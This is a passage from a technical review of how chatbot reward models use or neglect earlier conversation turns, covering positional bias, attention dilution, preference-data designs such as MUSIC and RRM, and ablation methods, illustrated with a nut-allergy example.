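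The simplest version of the problem, retrieving one sentence from a long document, has since become much milder. An overview published by O'Reilly describes real progress on needle-in-a-haystack tests, which measure this skill, and notes that Google reported near-perfect results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But finding a sentence when asked for it is easier than noticing that an old remark is relevant to a new request, which is what a reward model has to do in the nut allergy example.

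Harder tests still show an effect of position. Zhang and Cui (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed reasoning tasks at different points in long inputs of filler text. In an initial set of five models, 76% of the wrong answers to tasks in the middle matched the surrounding filler, compared with 22% for tasks at the end. The models had evidently answered from the wrong part of the input. With inputs of about 8,000 tokens, repeating the task at the end brought accuracy on middle tasks to within 4 percentage points of accuracy on end tasks in all nine models tested. The models could do the tasks, so the middle position very likely caused the errors.

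The shape also depends on how much of the context window (the longest input a model can take) the conversation fills. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the disadvantage of the middle is greatest when the input fills up to half of the window. Beyond that, the advantage of the beginning fades, leaving a preference for whatever is closer to the end. A reward model with a short window could therefore show a simple recency bias on a conversation where a model with a longer window would show a U-shaped one.

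*LongR* (2026) found no effect of position on its reward. It trains language models to reason over long documents, using a verifier model to reward them for consulting useful passages. To check whether the verifier favoured evidence near the end, the developers placed the evidence 5%, 50% and 95% of the way through the document. The mean rewards were 0.86, 0.86 and 0.85. This reward was for work on documents, not dialogues, but the result shows that a reward computed by a language model need not be U-shaped across positions.

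### How a prompt fades as the text grows

The profiles so far describe a text of fixed length, but a conversation grows, and attention is divided among more turns. If a remark of P tokens opens the conversation and t more tokens follow, uniform attention gives the remark a share of P/(P + t). For a 20-token remark about an allergy, that share is 17% after 100 further tokens and 0.3% after 6,000.

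Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this dilution inside language models. Xiang followed two different prompts with the same human-written text and measured how far apart the hidden states were after t tokens. Because the later text was identical, any remaining difference came from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly as t^(−α). Pure dilution would give α = 1, meaning that ten times as much text would leave a tenth of the difference.

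Beyond the first few layers, trained models had α of about 0.55–0.7. At α = 0.6, a tenfold increase in text reduces the difference to a quarter. The difference shrank more slowly in untrained networks, with α of about 0.2–0.5. The rate depended little on how much the prompts differed. In the last measured layer of the trained Pythia-160m model, α was 0.69 for prompts that differed by one word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences.

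The difference fades more slowly than it would from dilution alone, partly because it can reach a late token in two ways. The late token can attend to the prompt directly, or to tokens in between that already carry information from the prompt, which Xiang calls relay. The allergy can reach the final marker by the same two routes. In untrained networks, relay made up 73–97% of the late difference from the second layer on. Training weakened relay early, which is why the difference fades faster in trained models.

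Xiang also proved that the difference must eventually shrink almost as fast as 1/t. For trained networks, the constant in this bound is too large for the bound to be useful at the lengths measured, so the measured rates are the better guide.

#### Cancelling the dilution

The compensation experiment tested whether dilution causes the forgetting. Xiang added the term

γ · log((q + 1)/P)

to the raw attention score whenever a token at position q in the later text looked back at the prompt. With γ = 1 and otherwise uniform attention, this raises the prompt's weight just enough to offset the growth of the text. As a placebo, the same boost went to an equally long stretch at the start of the later text. The table gives results for the trained Pythia-160m. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so an increase is a cost.

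| Boost | α in the last measured layer | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.65 | – |
| prompt, half strength | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| placebo, half strength | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| prompt, full strength | 0.25 | 16.1% |
| placebo, full strength | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the forgetting far more than the placebo did. When Xiang tuned the boost separately for each attention head, the decay stopped, but perplexity rose by at least 140%, so that network was no longer working normally. The experiment is convincing evidence that these models forget because the prompt's share of attention shrinks. However, the models were small and had not been through chat or preference training.

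A separate test used real turns with a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The system prompt told the model to answer only in French, and a simulated user wrote eight messages in English. Without a boost, the share of French in the replies fell from 0.90 in the first turn to 0.81–0.87 in later turns. With a mild boost that grew with the length of the conversation, the share was 0.96 over the last three turns. A constant boost of the same average size did about as well, at 0.94. Xiang treats these differences as trends because each condition had only 32 conversations.

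Dilution, the loss of attention share as a dialogue grows, is different from positional bias. Under uniform attention in a single layer, a 20-token remark loses the same share whether it is in turn 1 or turn 4, because only the total length matters. An experiment that adds turns after the remark changes both its distance from the end and the dialogue's length, so it cannot isolate positional bias.

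Later text can also carry information from an earlier remark. In Xiang's tests with freely generated text, a simple classifier could usually still identify the prompt's language from the words alone after 512 tokens, but details of the prompt were no longer detectable. In a dialogue, an assistant that writes "since you avoid nuts" in turn 5 repeats information about the allergy from turn 1. A reward model could then respond to the mention in turn 5 without using turn 1.

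### Neglected middle turns in chat models

The most direct evidence on turns comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025), which split complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Across six kinds of task, 15 language models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once.

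In one task, the user supplied new documents at every turn and the assistant wrote an updated summary that cited its sources, so the citations show which turns the models used. After two turns, 48% of the citations went to documents from turn 1 and 49% to those from turn 2. After eight turns, an even split would have given each turn about 12%, but the documents from turn 8 received 20% of the citations, while those from turns 2 and 3 received 8%. The models favoured the first and last turns over those in between, a pattern Laban and colleagues call "loss-in-middle-turns". All 15 models showed some of it, but the stronger ones typically showed less.

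This matches the U-shape, though attention may not be the only cause. The assistant's earlier summaries stayed in the conversation, and the first could cite only documents from turn 1. A model that built each summary on the previous one would keep citing those documents even if it never attended to turn 1 again.

Reliance on old answers did real damage elsewhere in the study. On code and maths tasks, models that first attempted a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. Another test added a final message that repeated every piece of the instruction:

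| Model | Pieces over several turns | Same, plus a final recap | All pieces in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

The recap recovered roughly half of the loss. It also put everything the model needed into the last message, so neglect of the middle turns is unlikely to explain the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points. More likely, the earlier turns still influenced the model, and its own mistaken answers misled it. A model with a complete final-turn bias would have ignored those answers.

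Later studies show that the wider problem persists in some newer models and that training can reduce it. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and between 59.0 and 64.3 on later ones. Most of the drop came right after the first turn and scores then levelled off, so the result isn't evidence that the model neglected middle turns in particular. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of long dialogues, calls for models that can better tell a distant referent from a plausible recent alternative. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models on conversations like those Laban and colleagues used, without help from any stronger model. This closed 75–100% of the gap between multi-turn and single-turn performance on the maths task.

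### From language models to reward models

If a reward model kept the attention profile of its underlying language model, it would be most likely to underweight the middle turns. The allergy would affect the score more if it appeared in turn 1 than in turn 4, and most if it appeared in turn 7. The opening turn would be only partly protected, because the very first tokens, which gain most from the causal mask, usually belong to the chat template or a system prompt and not to the user. Dilution would also weaken turn 1 as the conversation grew, and if the input nearly filled the context window, only a recency bias could remain.

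A turn can influence the last hidden state without affecting the choice between two replies. Rollout treats the network as a fixed weighted sum of its inputs, so a shared turn 1 cancels out of the margin between two equally long replies, just as the history's hidden states do under mean pooling. Turn 1 can affect the choice only if the network responds to the combination of "nut allergy" and "almonds". That requires attention weights or later processing that depend on both, which rollout leaves out. A strong influence for turn 1 therefore means that information about it is available at the end of the conversation, but the model must still learn in training to use it. High attention weights don't prove that the model uses the information either, as discussed in the section on tracing the score.

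Preference training may also change the attention profile itself. In Xiang's measurements, ordinary training changed the rate of forgetting within the first 512 steps, and *Found in Conversation* shows that later training can change how a finished model handles several turns. Fein and colleagues found that scalar reward models differ in how they treat the order of answer options, and that one based on DeBERTa strongly favours the last option. Researchers have measured attention in a trained reward model and tried to reshape it through interaction distillation, which a later section covers. How far training moves a reward model from the inherited U-shape depends on whether its preference pairs include any in which an early or middle turn decides the label.

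## What preference pairs teach about earlier turns

In most preference pairs drawn from dialogues, the two conversations are identical until the last reply. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two conversations' rewards. Training on such pairs therefore gives a reward model no direct signal about the quality of earlier assistant turns, and may teach it only weakly to use those turns when comparing the last replies.

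### What cancels from the margin

Write x for the history and y for the last reply. We can split any score into three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y).

Here a(x) is what the history contributes regardless of the reply, b(y) is what the reply contributes on average over many histories, and c(x, y) is what depends on the combination. For two replies A and B to the same history,

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = b(A) − b(B) + c(x, A) − c(x, B).

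The two a(x) terms cancel, so changing a(x) doesn't affect the loss. If the assistant gave wrong advice in turn 3, both conversations in the pair contain it, and the annotator's choice between them gives no information about how bad it was. After training on such pairs alone, the model might give a higher a(x) to histories with bad assistant turns than to histories with good ones. Training does change a(x) as a side effect, because the network doesn't store a, b and c separately, but the loss doesn't constrain that change.

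This is mostly harmless when developers train a chatbot by comparing several replies to the same conversation, because a(x) cancels there too. It becomes a problem when they use the reward model to compare whole conversations with different earlier turns, because the untrained a(x) then affects the comparison.

The history can affect the choice between two last replies only through c. In one version of the nut-allergy example, deleting the allergy from turn 1 raised the margin in favour of the almond snack from 0.5 to 1.5. Few conversations mention a nut allergy, so b(A) − b(B) would be about 1.5, and c would contribute about −1 for the allergic user. The safe snack would win only if c's contribution were below −1.5.

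The easiest part of the history to use is the user's latest message. Write q for that message and e for everything before it, and split c again:

c(x, y) = c_q(q, y) + c_e(e, q, y).

The first term measures how well the reply suits the latest message, and the second measures the effect of the earlier turns. If c_q were strong and c_e were absent, a reward model would detect a reply to the wrong question but ignore turns 1 to 7.

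### Why the history's part can stay weak

For a pair in which the chosen reply leads by a margin m, the gradient of the loss is

−(1 − σ(m)) × (gradient of m).

The factor 1 − σ(m) sets how much a pair with margin m changes the model. Suppose b alone gives a margin of 3 because the rejected reply is rude. The factor is then 1 − σ(3) ≈ 0.05, about a tenth of its value when the scores are equal. Even if the pair also shows how a reply should fit the history, the model will learn little about that from it.

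A reward model can have high accuracy even if it ignores earlier turns. Suppose 95% of pairs can be judged correctly from the replies alone, and the model guesses on the rest. It gets half of its guesses right, so it scores 97.5% without using the history. Using the history perfectly would add only 2.5 points.

Small gradients from the easy pairs are only part of the explanation, because they also increase the rare pairs' share of the total gradient weight. If the easy 95% of pairs have a margin of 3 and the other 5% have a margin of zero, the rare pairs supply over a third of that weight. The allergy pair, with the safe snack labelled better, would have a factor of 0.62, about 13 times that of the rude-reply pair.

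The more serious obstacle is that b can fit the rare pairs too. The model can lower its loss on the allergy pair either by learning that almonds are unsafe for this user or by giving every almond snack a lower score. Mao, Xu and colleagues (*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, 2025) point out that a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible replies, so different examples usually contain different reply pairs. A model can therefore keep reducing its training loss without using the prompts. They found signs of this in a published reward model, whose margins changed little when they swapped in other prompts.

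This shortcut fails if the same two replies appear under two histories with opposite labels. B should win when the allergy is in turn 1, and A should win when it isn't. The difference b(A) − b(B) is the same in both cases, so the best result from b alone is a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69 on each pair, and any improvement has to come from c.

### Datasets that vary only the last reply

Li and colleagues observe that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs or pairs of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. Their examples include Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train several leading reward models. They don't count how often the earlier turns decide the label.

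The practice saves annotators' time, because comparing two long conversations that differ subtly in several places takes much more work than comparing two replies. It also suits the narrower task of scoring a last reply given its history, where the model needs only c from the earlier turns. But it doesn't train the model to judge whole conversations.

### MUSIC: pairs that differ over several turns

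Li and colleagues created MUSIC to fill this gap without human annotators. It generates pairs of conversations that diverge early and differ in quality at every turn after that. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant.

1. The program takes a conversation from the existing dataset, picks one of its turns at random and keeps everything up to that turn as a shared opening.
2. It makes two copies of the opening, one to become the chosen conversation and the other the rejected one.
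3. In each copy, the simulated user writes the next message.
4. In the chosen copy, the simulated assistant answers that message normally.
5. In the rejected copy, the assistant first rewrites the message as a related but different request, then writes a good answer to the rewritten request. Only the answer goes into the conversation.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 for up to five turns.

The rejected conversation therefore consists of competent replies that each answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked. If a user asked for a quick snack, for example, the rejected reply might be a good recipe for a slow dinner. These pairs are harder to tell apart than pairs with rude or garbled rejected replies, because b alone helps less.

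The shared opening still cancels, but the later turns differ between the two conversations and contribute differently to their scores. The model can now lower its loss by recognising a bad assistant reply in the middle of a conversation.

#### Results

Li and colleagues trained two scalar reward models from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one on about 73,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset and one on those pairs plus about 31,000 from MUSIC. For the main test, they took 1,000 opening prompts from two datasets. At each of three turns, a Gemma assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one to keep. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations, with each pair presented in both orders.

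Gemini preferred the conversations guided by the MUSIC-trained model on both sets of prompts, and that model's lead generally grew with the number of candidates. The results on RewardBench, a standard test of mostly single-turn pairs, were as follows.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 85.7 | 91.9 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 78.6 |
| Skywork + MUSIC | 87.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 82.5 |

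This evidence from reward models on dialogues shows that changing the pairs can improve the conversations a reward model selects, but not that the model made more use of earlier turns. The gain on single-turn reasoning, which surprised Li and colleagues, suggests another explanation. Pairs of on-target and off-target answers train a model to score a reply by how well it fits the request just before it, which improves c_q. Better choices at each of three turns would produce better conversations even if c_e had stayed at zero.

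The way the pairs are built leaves the same doubt. Step 5 spoils every new reply in the rejected conversation, including the last, so a model can often rank the pair correctly from the final turn alone. The simulated user may also reveal which conversation is the rejected one by repeating a question that the assistant failed to answer. A stricter version would spoil one middle turn and end both conversations with the same final message and reply, so that the model could find the difference only in the middle.

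Gemini also wrote the synthetic pairs, simulated the user in the test and judged the results, so the MUSIC-trained model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. The judge's instructions covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, but not consistency between turns. Li and colleagues removed every training conversation over 2,048 tokens and tested only three turns, so the results give little guidance for long dialogues. They did not move, remove or alter individual turns to find out which ones affected the score.

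Some of the baseline's disadvantage could also come from overfitting. Both models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, which is about 2.2 passes through the original data but only 1.5 through the combined set.

### Separating prompt-free from prompt-related reward

Other researchers have tried to make reward models depend more on the prompt without writing new conversations. Mao and colleagues first measure how much of a margin comes from the replies alone. They call this part the prompt-free reward, which corresponds to b, and the rest the prompt-related reward, which corresponds to c.

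To separate them, take one pair of replies and let m(x) be its margin under prompt x. The prompt-free gap is the number d for which

average over x of σ(m(x) − d) = 1/2.

After subtracting d, the prompt-free preference, the model favours neither reply on average across prompts, so any preference that remains must come from the particular prompt. The average gives more weight to prompts that would plausibly have produced the two replies. It falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search can find the d that makes it zero. Mao and colleagues derive this zero-average condition from information theory. They require the prompt-related preference to share no information with the prompt-free one and, within that limit, to keep as much information as possible.

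In the allergy example, suppose 1 in 100 equally weighted histories mentions a nut allergy. The margin is 0.5 in those histories and 1.5 in the others. The condition then gives d ≈ 1.49, and the prompt-related part for the allergic user is −0.99.

During training, the method computes d for every pair in a batch, with the chosen reply first, and splits the pairs into those with small gaps and those with large ones. It updates the model only on the small-gap pairs and returns the rest to the pool for a limited number of later attempts. Training on a large-gap pair adds little if the model already ranks it correctly for the right reason. If the model ranks it correctly only because of length or style, further training strengthens its reliance on those features.

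#### A test with flipped labels

In one experiment, Mao and colleagues used pairs that b alone cannot fit. They took examples from SHP, an open preference dataset, and added a copy of each with the label reversed. To justify the reversal, they appended an instruction to the copied prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever favored the reply that had originally lost.

Ordinary training on this mixture produced a reward model that favoured the originally rejected replies whatever the prompt. It averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on the original examples alone gave 52.0%, and training on the mixture with the new method gave 51.6%.

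The first result shows that label-flipping pairs don't guarantee that a model will learn to use the prompt, even though the best solution requires it. The second is less impressive than it looks because, as Mao and colleagues explain, their method gave priority to the original examples, so it may have recovered mainly by training less on the flipped ones. The reward model was also small, with one billion parameters.

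#### Results with ordinary data

Larger models improved more clearly. With 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72% to 82% for a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral-7B.

Mao and colleagues also used reward models to choose training data for chatbots. On the two-turn questions of MT-Bench, the chatbot trained with their reward model scored 8.44 on the first turn and 8.03 on the second, compared with 7.83 and 6.51 for the one trained with the ordinary reward model. The larger gain on the second turn is encouraging, because earlier context starts to matter there. But these scores measure the chatbot's replies rather than the reward model's judgments, and two-turn conversations have no middle turns to test.

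A large prompt-free gap isn't always a bias, either, because a rude or incoherent reply is worse in almost every conversation. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward isn't necessarily the sum of two parts, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score on its own.

### Borrowing replies from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) change the training pairs instead of choosing among them. They argue that ordinary data doesn't let a reward model separate quality from what they call context-free artifacts, such as length, bold type and stock openings. If the chosen reply is longer in 80% of pairs, a model can reach 80% accuracy by always picking the longer one.

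Their method borrows replies from other prompts in the dataset and labels the new pairs by rule.

- If one reply was written for the prompt and the other was borrowed, the first wins, even if annotators had rejected it in its original pair.
- If both replies were borrowed, the result is a tie.

In the first kind of pair, length and formatting no longer predict the winner, so the model has to rely on whether the reply fits the prompt. The second kind is a tie, which penalizes b directly. The loss on a tie is lowest when the margin is zero, so any preference for longer or better-formatted text increases the loss.

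Liu and colleagues tested this on a model that reads both replies together and picks one, rather than on a scalar reward model. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%.

For long dialogues, however, borrowed replies are too easy to spot. If the user asks for an evening snack, the model can reject a reply about tax law from the latest message alone. These pairs strengthen c_q but provide almost no training signal for c_e.

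### Recovering the prompt from the reply

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a measure of relevance to the loss. They reason that a reply that addresses a prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct what the prompt was about.

They collected 20,000 prompts with four replies each and trained a decoder, a simple linear map, to predict a vector representing the prompt from the features of a reply. The four replies differ in style but share a prompt, so the decoder learns to rely on what they have in common. Its squared error s is low when the reply matches the prompt. The reward model then trains on

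loss = −log σ((r_chosen − r_rejected) + k(s_chosen − s_rejected)),

where k sets the strength of the effect. If the chosen reply matches the prompt better, the added term is negative, the loss is larger and the model has to widen its own margin. If the chosen reply matches less well, the update is smaller.

The decoder distinguished original replies from longer or more flattering rewrites 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at picking the reply people preferred, so it does not measure general quality. Lu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with their own adaptation of RRM to scalar reward models. The table gives each method's accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

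| Base model | Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ordinary | 97.77 | 54.82 | 83.24 | 66.18 | 72.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RRM | 96.37 | 57.24 | 68.92 | 79.52 | 75.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | decoder | 96.93 | 58.99 | 79.05 | 71.56 | 74.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 85.93 |
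| Gemma-2-9B | decoder | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 86.83 |

Both methods improved overall accuracy but lowered it on safety. Lu and colleagues say their method lost accuracy there because a refusal can look off-topic next to a direct answer to a harmful request. They therefore switch off the added term for the most extreme 7% of pairs. RRM may have a similar problem, because one refusal fits many harmful prompts and the rule for borrowed replies would still mark it as wrong. That explanation is uncertain, since RRM improved safety scores in Mao and colleagues' experiments.

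Another experiment tests more directly whether reward models use the prompt. Lu and colleagues had a language model write two long versions of a good reply, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly from the question. The ordinary 9B reward model preferred the on-topic version only 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. The decoder method raised this to 64.2%. The prompts were single-turn, so the ordinary model missed mismatches with a question directly before the reply. A mismatch with turn 1 of a long dialogue should be harder to notice.

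Lu and colleagues say that their method doesn't capture dependencies between turns, and the allergy example suggests why extending it would be difficult. A safe snack recipe doesn't have to mention nuts, so nobody could reconstruct the allergy from it. The almond recipe contains more information about nuts and might even get the lower error.

### Changing the history instead of the reply

The methods from Mao et al., Liu et al. and Lu et al. all treat the prompt as one block and were developed mainly on single-turn data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a related method that filters features such as length out of the reward. This removes some of the competition from b but doesn't teach the model how to use turn 1.

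To train c_e, developers could take a preference pair, change only an earlier turn and reverse the label, keeping the latest message and both replies the same. In the allergy example, one pair would mention the allergy in turn 1 and label the safe snack better. In the other pair, the user would say in turn 1 that they love almonds, and the almond snack would be labeled better. Only the change in turn 1 could explain the reversed label.

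*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) uses a similar design to stop language models from giving in to social pressure. It pairs each question with two opposite contexts, each with its own reference answer. A reply earns a high reward only if it supports the reference answer for its context, so an answer that ignores the context can't score well in both cases. However, the reward is a hand-written formula, not a model trained on preferences. Mao and colleagues' experiment is also a reason for caution, because their model learned a shortcut even with reversed labels.

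### How raters weigh early and late turns

Better pairs won't help if the people who label them overlook the early turns, because even a reward model that fit their labels perfectly would reproduce the oversight.

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with one of four chatbots for six turns. The crowdworkers marked each reply as it arrived, for example on whether it was interesting or sounded human, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. When the researchers used the six marks to predict the final rating in a regression, marks from later turns generally had larger coefficients. The researchers interpret this as a possible recency bias.

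Psychologists have found both primacy and recency effects in how people combine impressions. Smith and colleagues note that recency is stronger when people judge immediately, as these workers did. Annotators who compare two final replies are in a similar position, because they have just read the replies and the first turn is much further up the transcript.

The regression doesn't prove that raters neglected earlier turns. The first turns were mostly greetings, which reveal little about a chatbot. A rating for turn 6 may also reflect irritation at something the chatbot had repeated since turn 2, so it could include information from the whole conversation. The study averaged fewer than 70 final ratings per chatbot, and its chatbots were far weaker than current ones.

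The same study shows how much the rating procedure matters. Workers compared a chatbot trained on dialogues with a version without that training, whose replies often made less sense in context. Workers who chose between two replies during a live chat picked the trained version as more human in 84% of choices after the first turn. Others, who read two finished conversations, picked it only 54% of the time. Smith and colleagues suggest that nonsensical replies are obvious during a chat but easier to miss in a transcript.

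When the chatbots differed in typical reply length, the result was reversed. Workers preferred the chatbot with longer replies in 77% of comparisons between finished conversations, against 67% of choices made turn by turn. Raters who label whole conversations can therefore see patterns that build up over several turns, but they may miss a single bad reply in the middle.

### How often a conversation needs its history

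Earlier turns may also have little influence on the labels because they seldom matter. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each 5 to 10 turns long. Its evidence is about language models that write replies, not reward models.

GPT-5 classified every user message after the first. It labeled 36.4% as new requests that made sense without the earlier conversation. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and the remaining 33.1% referred back without such feedback. In a separate analysis of 150 conversations, 40% of user messages referred to nothing earlier than the exchange just before them.

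Four language models then wrote replies with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 compared these with replies written from the full conversation. When the models saw only the previous exchange and the latest message, three of the four kept roughly the same quality and all four stayed on topic about as well, so the earlier turns added little on average. When they saw only the latest message, quality fell substantially for every model.

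Keeping all the user's messages but replacing each assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping the full history. Laban and colleagues also found that old replies can do harm, and Huang and colleagues identified errors carried over from earlier replies in about 14% of replies. In the most common kind, the model kept following an earlier reply instead of the user's new instruction. A reward model could often catch this kind of error from the latest message alone, even though an earlier turn caused it.

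These figures probably understate how often the early turns matter, because a message can make sense without the history and still depend on it. "What snack should I make this evening?" would count as a new request, but the right answer changes if the user mentioned an allergy in turn 1. An average over ordinary conversations also gives such a case no extra weight, however serious the consequences. The GPT-5 judge saw the whole conversation and could have penalised replies that overlooked an early remark, but Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found that earlier judges were poor at detecting such lapses without instructions on what to look for.

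The label on a preference pair, however, may depend on the history less often than the classification suggests. Even when a message refers to turn 2, one of the two replies can be so poor that anyone would reject it without reading turn 2. A developer who samples real conversations at random will therefore probably collect few pairs in which the label depends on an early turn. If the share were 1%, which is only a guess, a dataset the size of the one Li and colleagues started from would contain about 730 such pairs, spread across allergies, deadlines, names and every other kind of fact a user might mention once.

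## Removing or changing parts of the conversation

Researchers can test whether a reward model uses an early turn by removing or altering that turn and scoring the conversation again, an experiment called an ablation. An ablation requires no access to the model's internals and, unlike overall accuracy, directly measures the effect of one part of the history. Most of the evidence comes from reward models that scored single replies to single questions. Two studies included dialogues, but neither picked out conversations in which an early turn should determine the score.

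### Measuring the margin

In the nut-allergy example, the almond snack (reply A) scores 1.9 and the safe snack (reply B) scores 1.4. Suppose that deleting turn 1, which mentions the allergy, changes the scores to 2.0 and 1.4. Including turn 1 then moves A's score in the right direction, but only by 0.1. A's margin over B falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which lowers the probability of preferring the almonds from 65% to 62% under the Bradley–Terry formula. Turn 1 would have to lower the margin by more than 0.6 to put B ahead.

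Write h for the full history, h′ for the edited one and m for the margin between A and B. The effect of the edit on the choice is

E = m(h) − m(h′).

Here E = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The change in one reply's score cannot be used in place of E, because it includes whatever the history adds to both replies' scores.

Reward models also use different scales, so a shift of 0.1 may be large for one and negligible for another. Dividing each shift by the standard deviation of that model's scores over a test set makes the shifts comparable across models. A cruder measure is how often an edit that should reverse the ranking does reverse it.

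Experimenters can edit a turn in several ways:

- Deleting it removes the information but also shortens the conversation.
- Masking it keeps the length, and either hides the tokens from attention or overwrites them with placeholders.
- Replacing it with text from another conversation keeps the input fluent but may introduce a contradiction.
- Shuffling keeps all the words but changes their order, or pairs replies with the wrong histories.
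- A minimal edit changes only the deciding words, such as "nut allergy" to "pollen allergy".

The minimal edit gives the clearest result because it changes the right answer and almost nothing else. A model with a complete final-turn bias would give the same margin for both allergies. An equally small edit that should not matter, such as renaming the user's dog, shows how much the margin changes in response to irrelevant details. These edits test whether the model uses a turn in its original position. Testing for positional bias also requires moving the same content between turns, as the studies in the next section do.

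### Side effects of deletion

Deleting only the user's first message leaves a conversation that opens with an assistant reply, and a reward model's training data will contain few such inputs. Deleting the reply as well avoids this, but a later "as I told you" may then refer to something that is no longer there. Every remaining token also moves closer to the start and gets a larger share of attention, so the score could change even if turn 1 contained only a greeting.

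The opposite error can occur if a later reply repeats the allergy. Deleting turn 1 then leaves the information in place, so the experimenter has to remove every mention.

Small changes in format can have large effects. In *Poolwise*, a study of reward models as filters for training data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) paired replies with the wrong prompts and measured how far their scores fell, then repeated the test without the end-of-sequence marker. For URM, an eight-billion-parameter model, the fall shrank from 3.25 standard deviations to 0.28. Among the five main models whose template has this marker, removing it cut the fall by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four and by 0.57, about half, in Tulu-3. Removing the start-of-sequence marker made a difference of at most 0.12.

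These models have evidently learned to gather information at the final marker about how well the reply matches the prompt. Cheng and colleagues' 2023 reward models had not learned to use such a token well. If an ablation script accidentally dropped the marker, a current reward model would appear to ignore its prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also had a language model reword the prompts without changing the task. This moved scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations in their six main models, a rough measure of the noise. If the scores in the nut-allergy example had a standard deviation of 1, the allergy's effect of 0.1 would be no larger than the effect of rewording a prompt.

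### Masking from the front

Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, argues that reward models concentrate on the end of their input. Zang trained a scalar reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and read the score from the last token. Zang divided each test sequence (conversation history plus reply) into ten equal-length stages.

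Zang measured how much attention each stage received. Cumulative attention grew fairly steadily from stage to stage in sequences that the model classified correctly, but jumped in the late stages of misclassified sequences. Zang concludes that good decisions come from attention to the whole sequence, and that excessive attention to late tokens causes errors.

Zang also ran an ablation, masking the stages one after another from the front and recomputing the accuracy. Accuracy remained stable at first and dropped sharply only after 80% of the sequence was masked. Zang takes this as evidence that the model's attention weakens towards the front of the sequence, and attributes this to causal attention.

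The masking result does not establish such a defect, because the two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair typically share everything before the last reply. Masking the history therefore removes no text that distinguishes them. In a 1,000-token conversation that ends with a 200-token reply, masking the first 80% removes the history but leaves the whole reply, including every feature that makes one reply better than the other regardless of context.

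Even a perfect reward model could produce a nearly flat curve. If the replies alone settle 95% of the pairs, as in the previous section's example, masking the history would lower the model's accuracy only from 100% to 97.5%. The stable accuracy may mean that the model neglects the history, that the labels rarely depend on it, or both. To tell whether the model neglects the history, an experimenter would have to repeat the masking on pairs whose label depends on an early turn.

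Zang's explanation also misdescribes causal attention, which prevents tokens from interacting with later tokens, not with preceding ones as Zang writes. Wu and colleagues proved that causal attention by itself shifts influence towards the start, so if this reward model does concentrate on late tokens, something else must be the cause.

The comparison of right and wrong decisions is more suggestive, but it is only a correlation. Misclassified sequences may differ in other ways, such as having longer replies, which would fill more of the late stages and so receive more attention there.

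### Interaction distillation

Zang then tried to change the attention pattern through training, which is a stronger test than observing it. The method, interaction distillation, trains the reward model to imitate the attention of a smaller teacher model, DeBERTa-large, in which every token can attend to both earlier and later tokens. Zang first fine-tuned the teacher on SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

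1. The teacher reads the chosen conversation c and the rejected conversation r as one joined input. Its attention map, softmax(QKᵀ/√d), has four blocks: c to c, r to r, c to r and r to c.
2. The reward model, built on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, reads the two conversations separately, as usual.
3. The method takes the reward model's queries and keys and computes the four blocks that would result if every token could attend to every other token in both conversations. For the block from c to r, this is softmax(Q_c K_rᵀ/√d).
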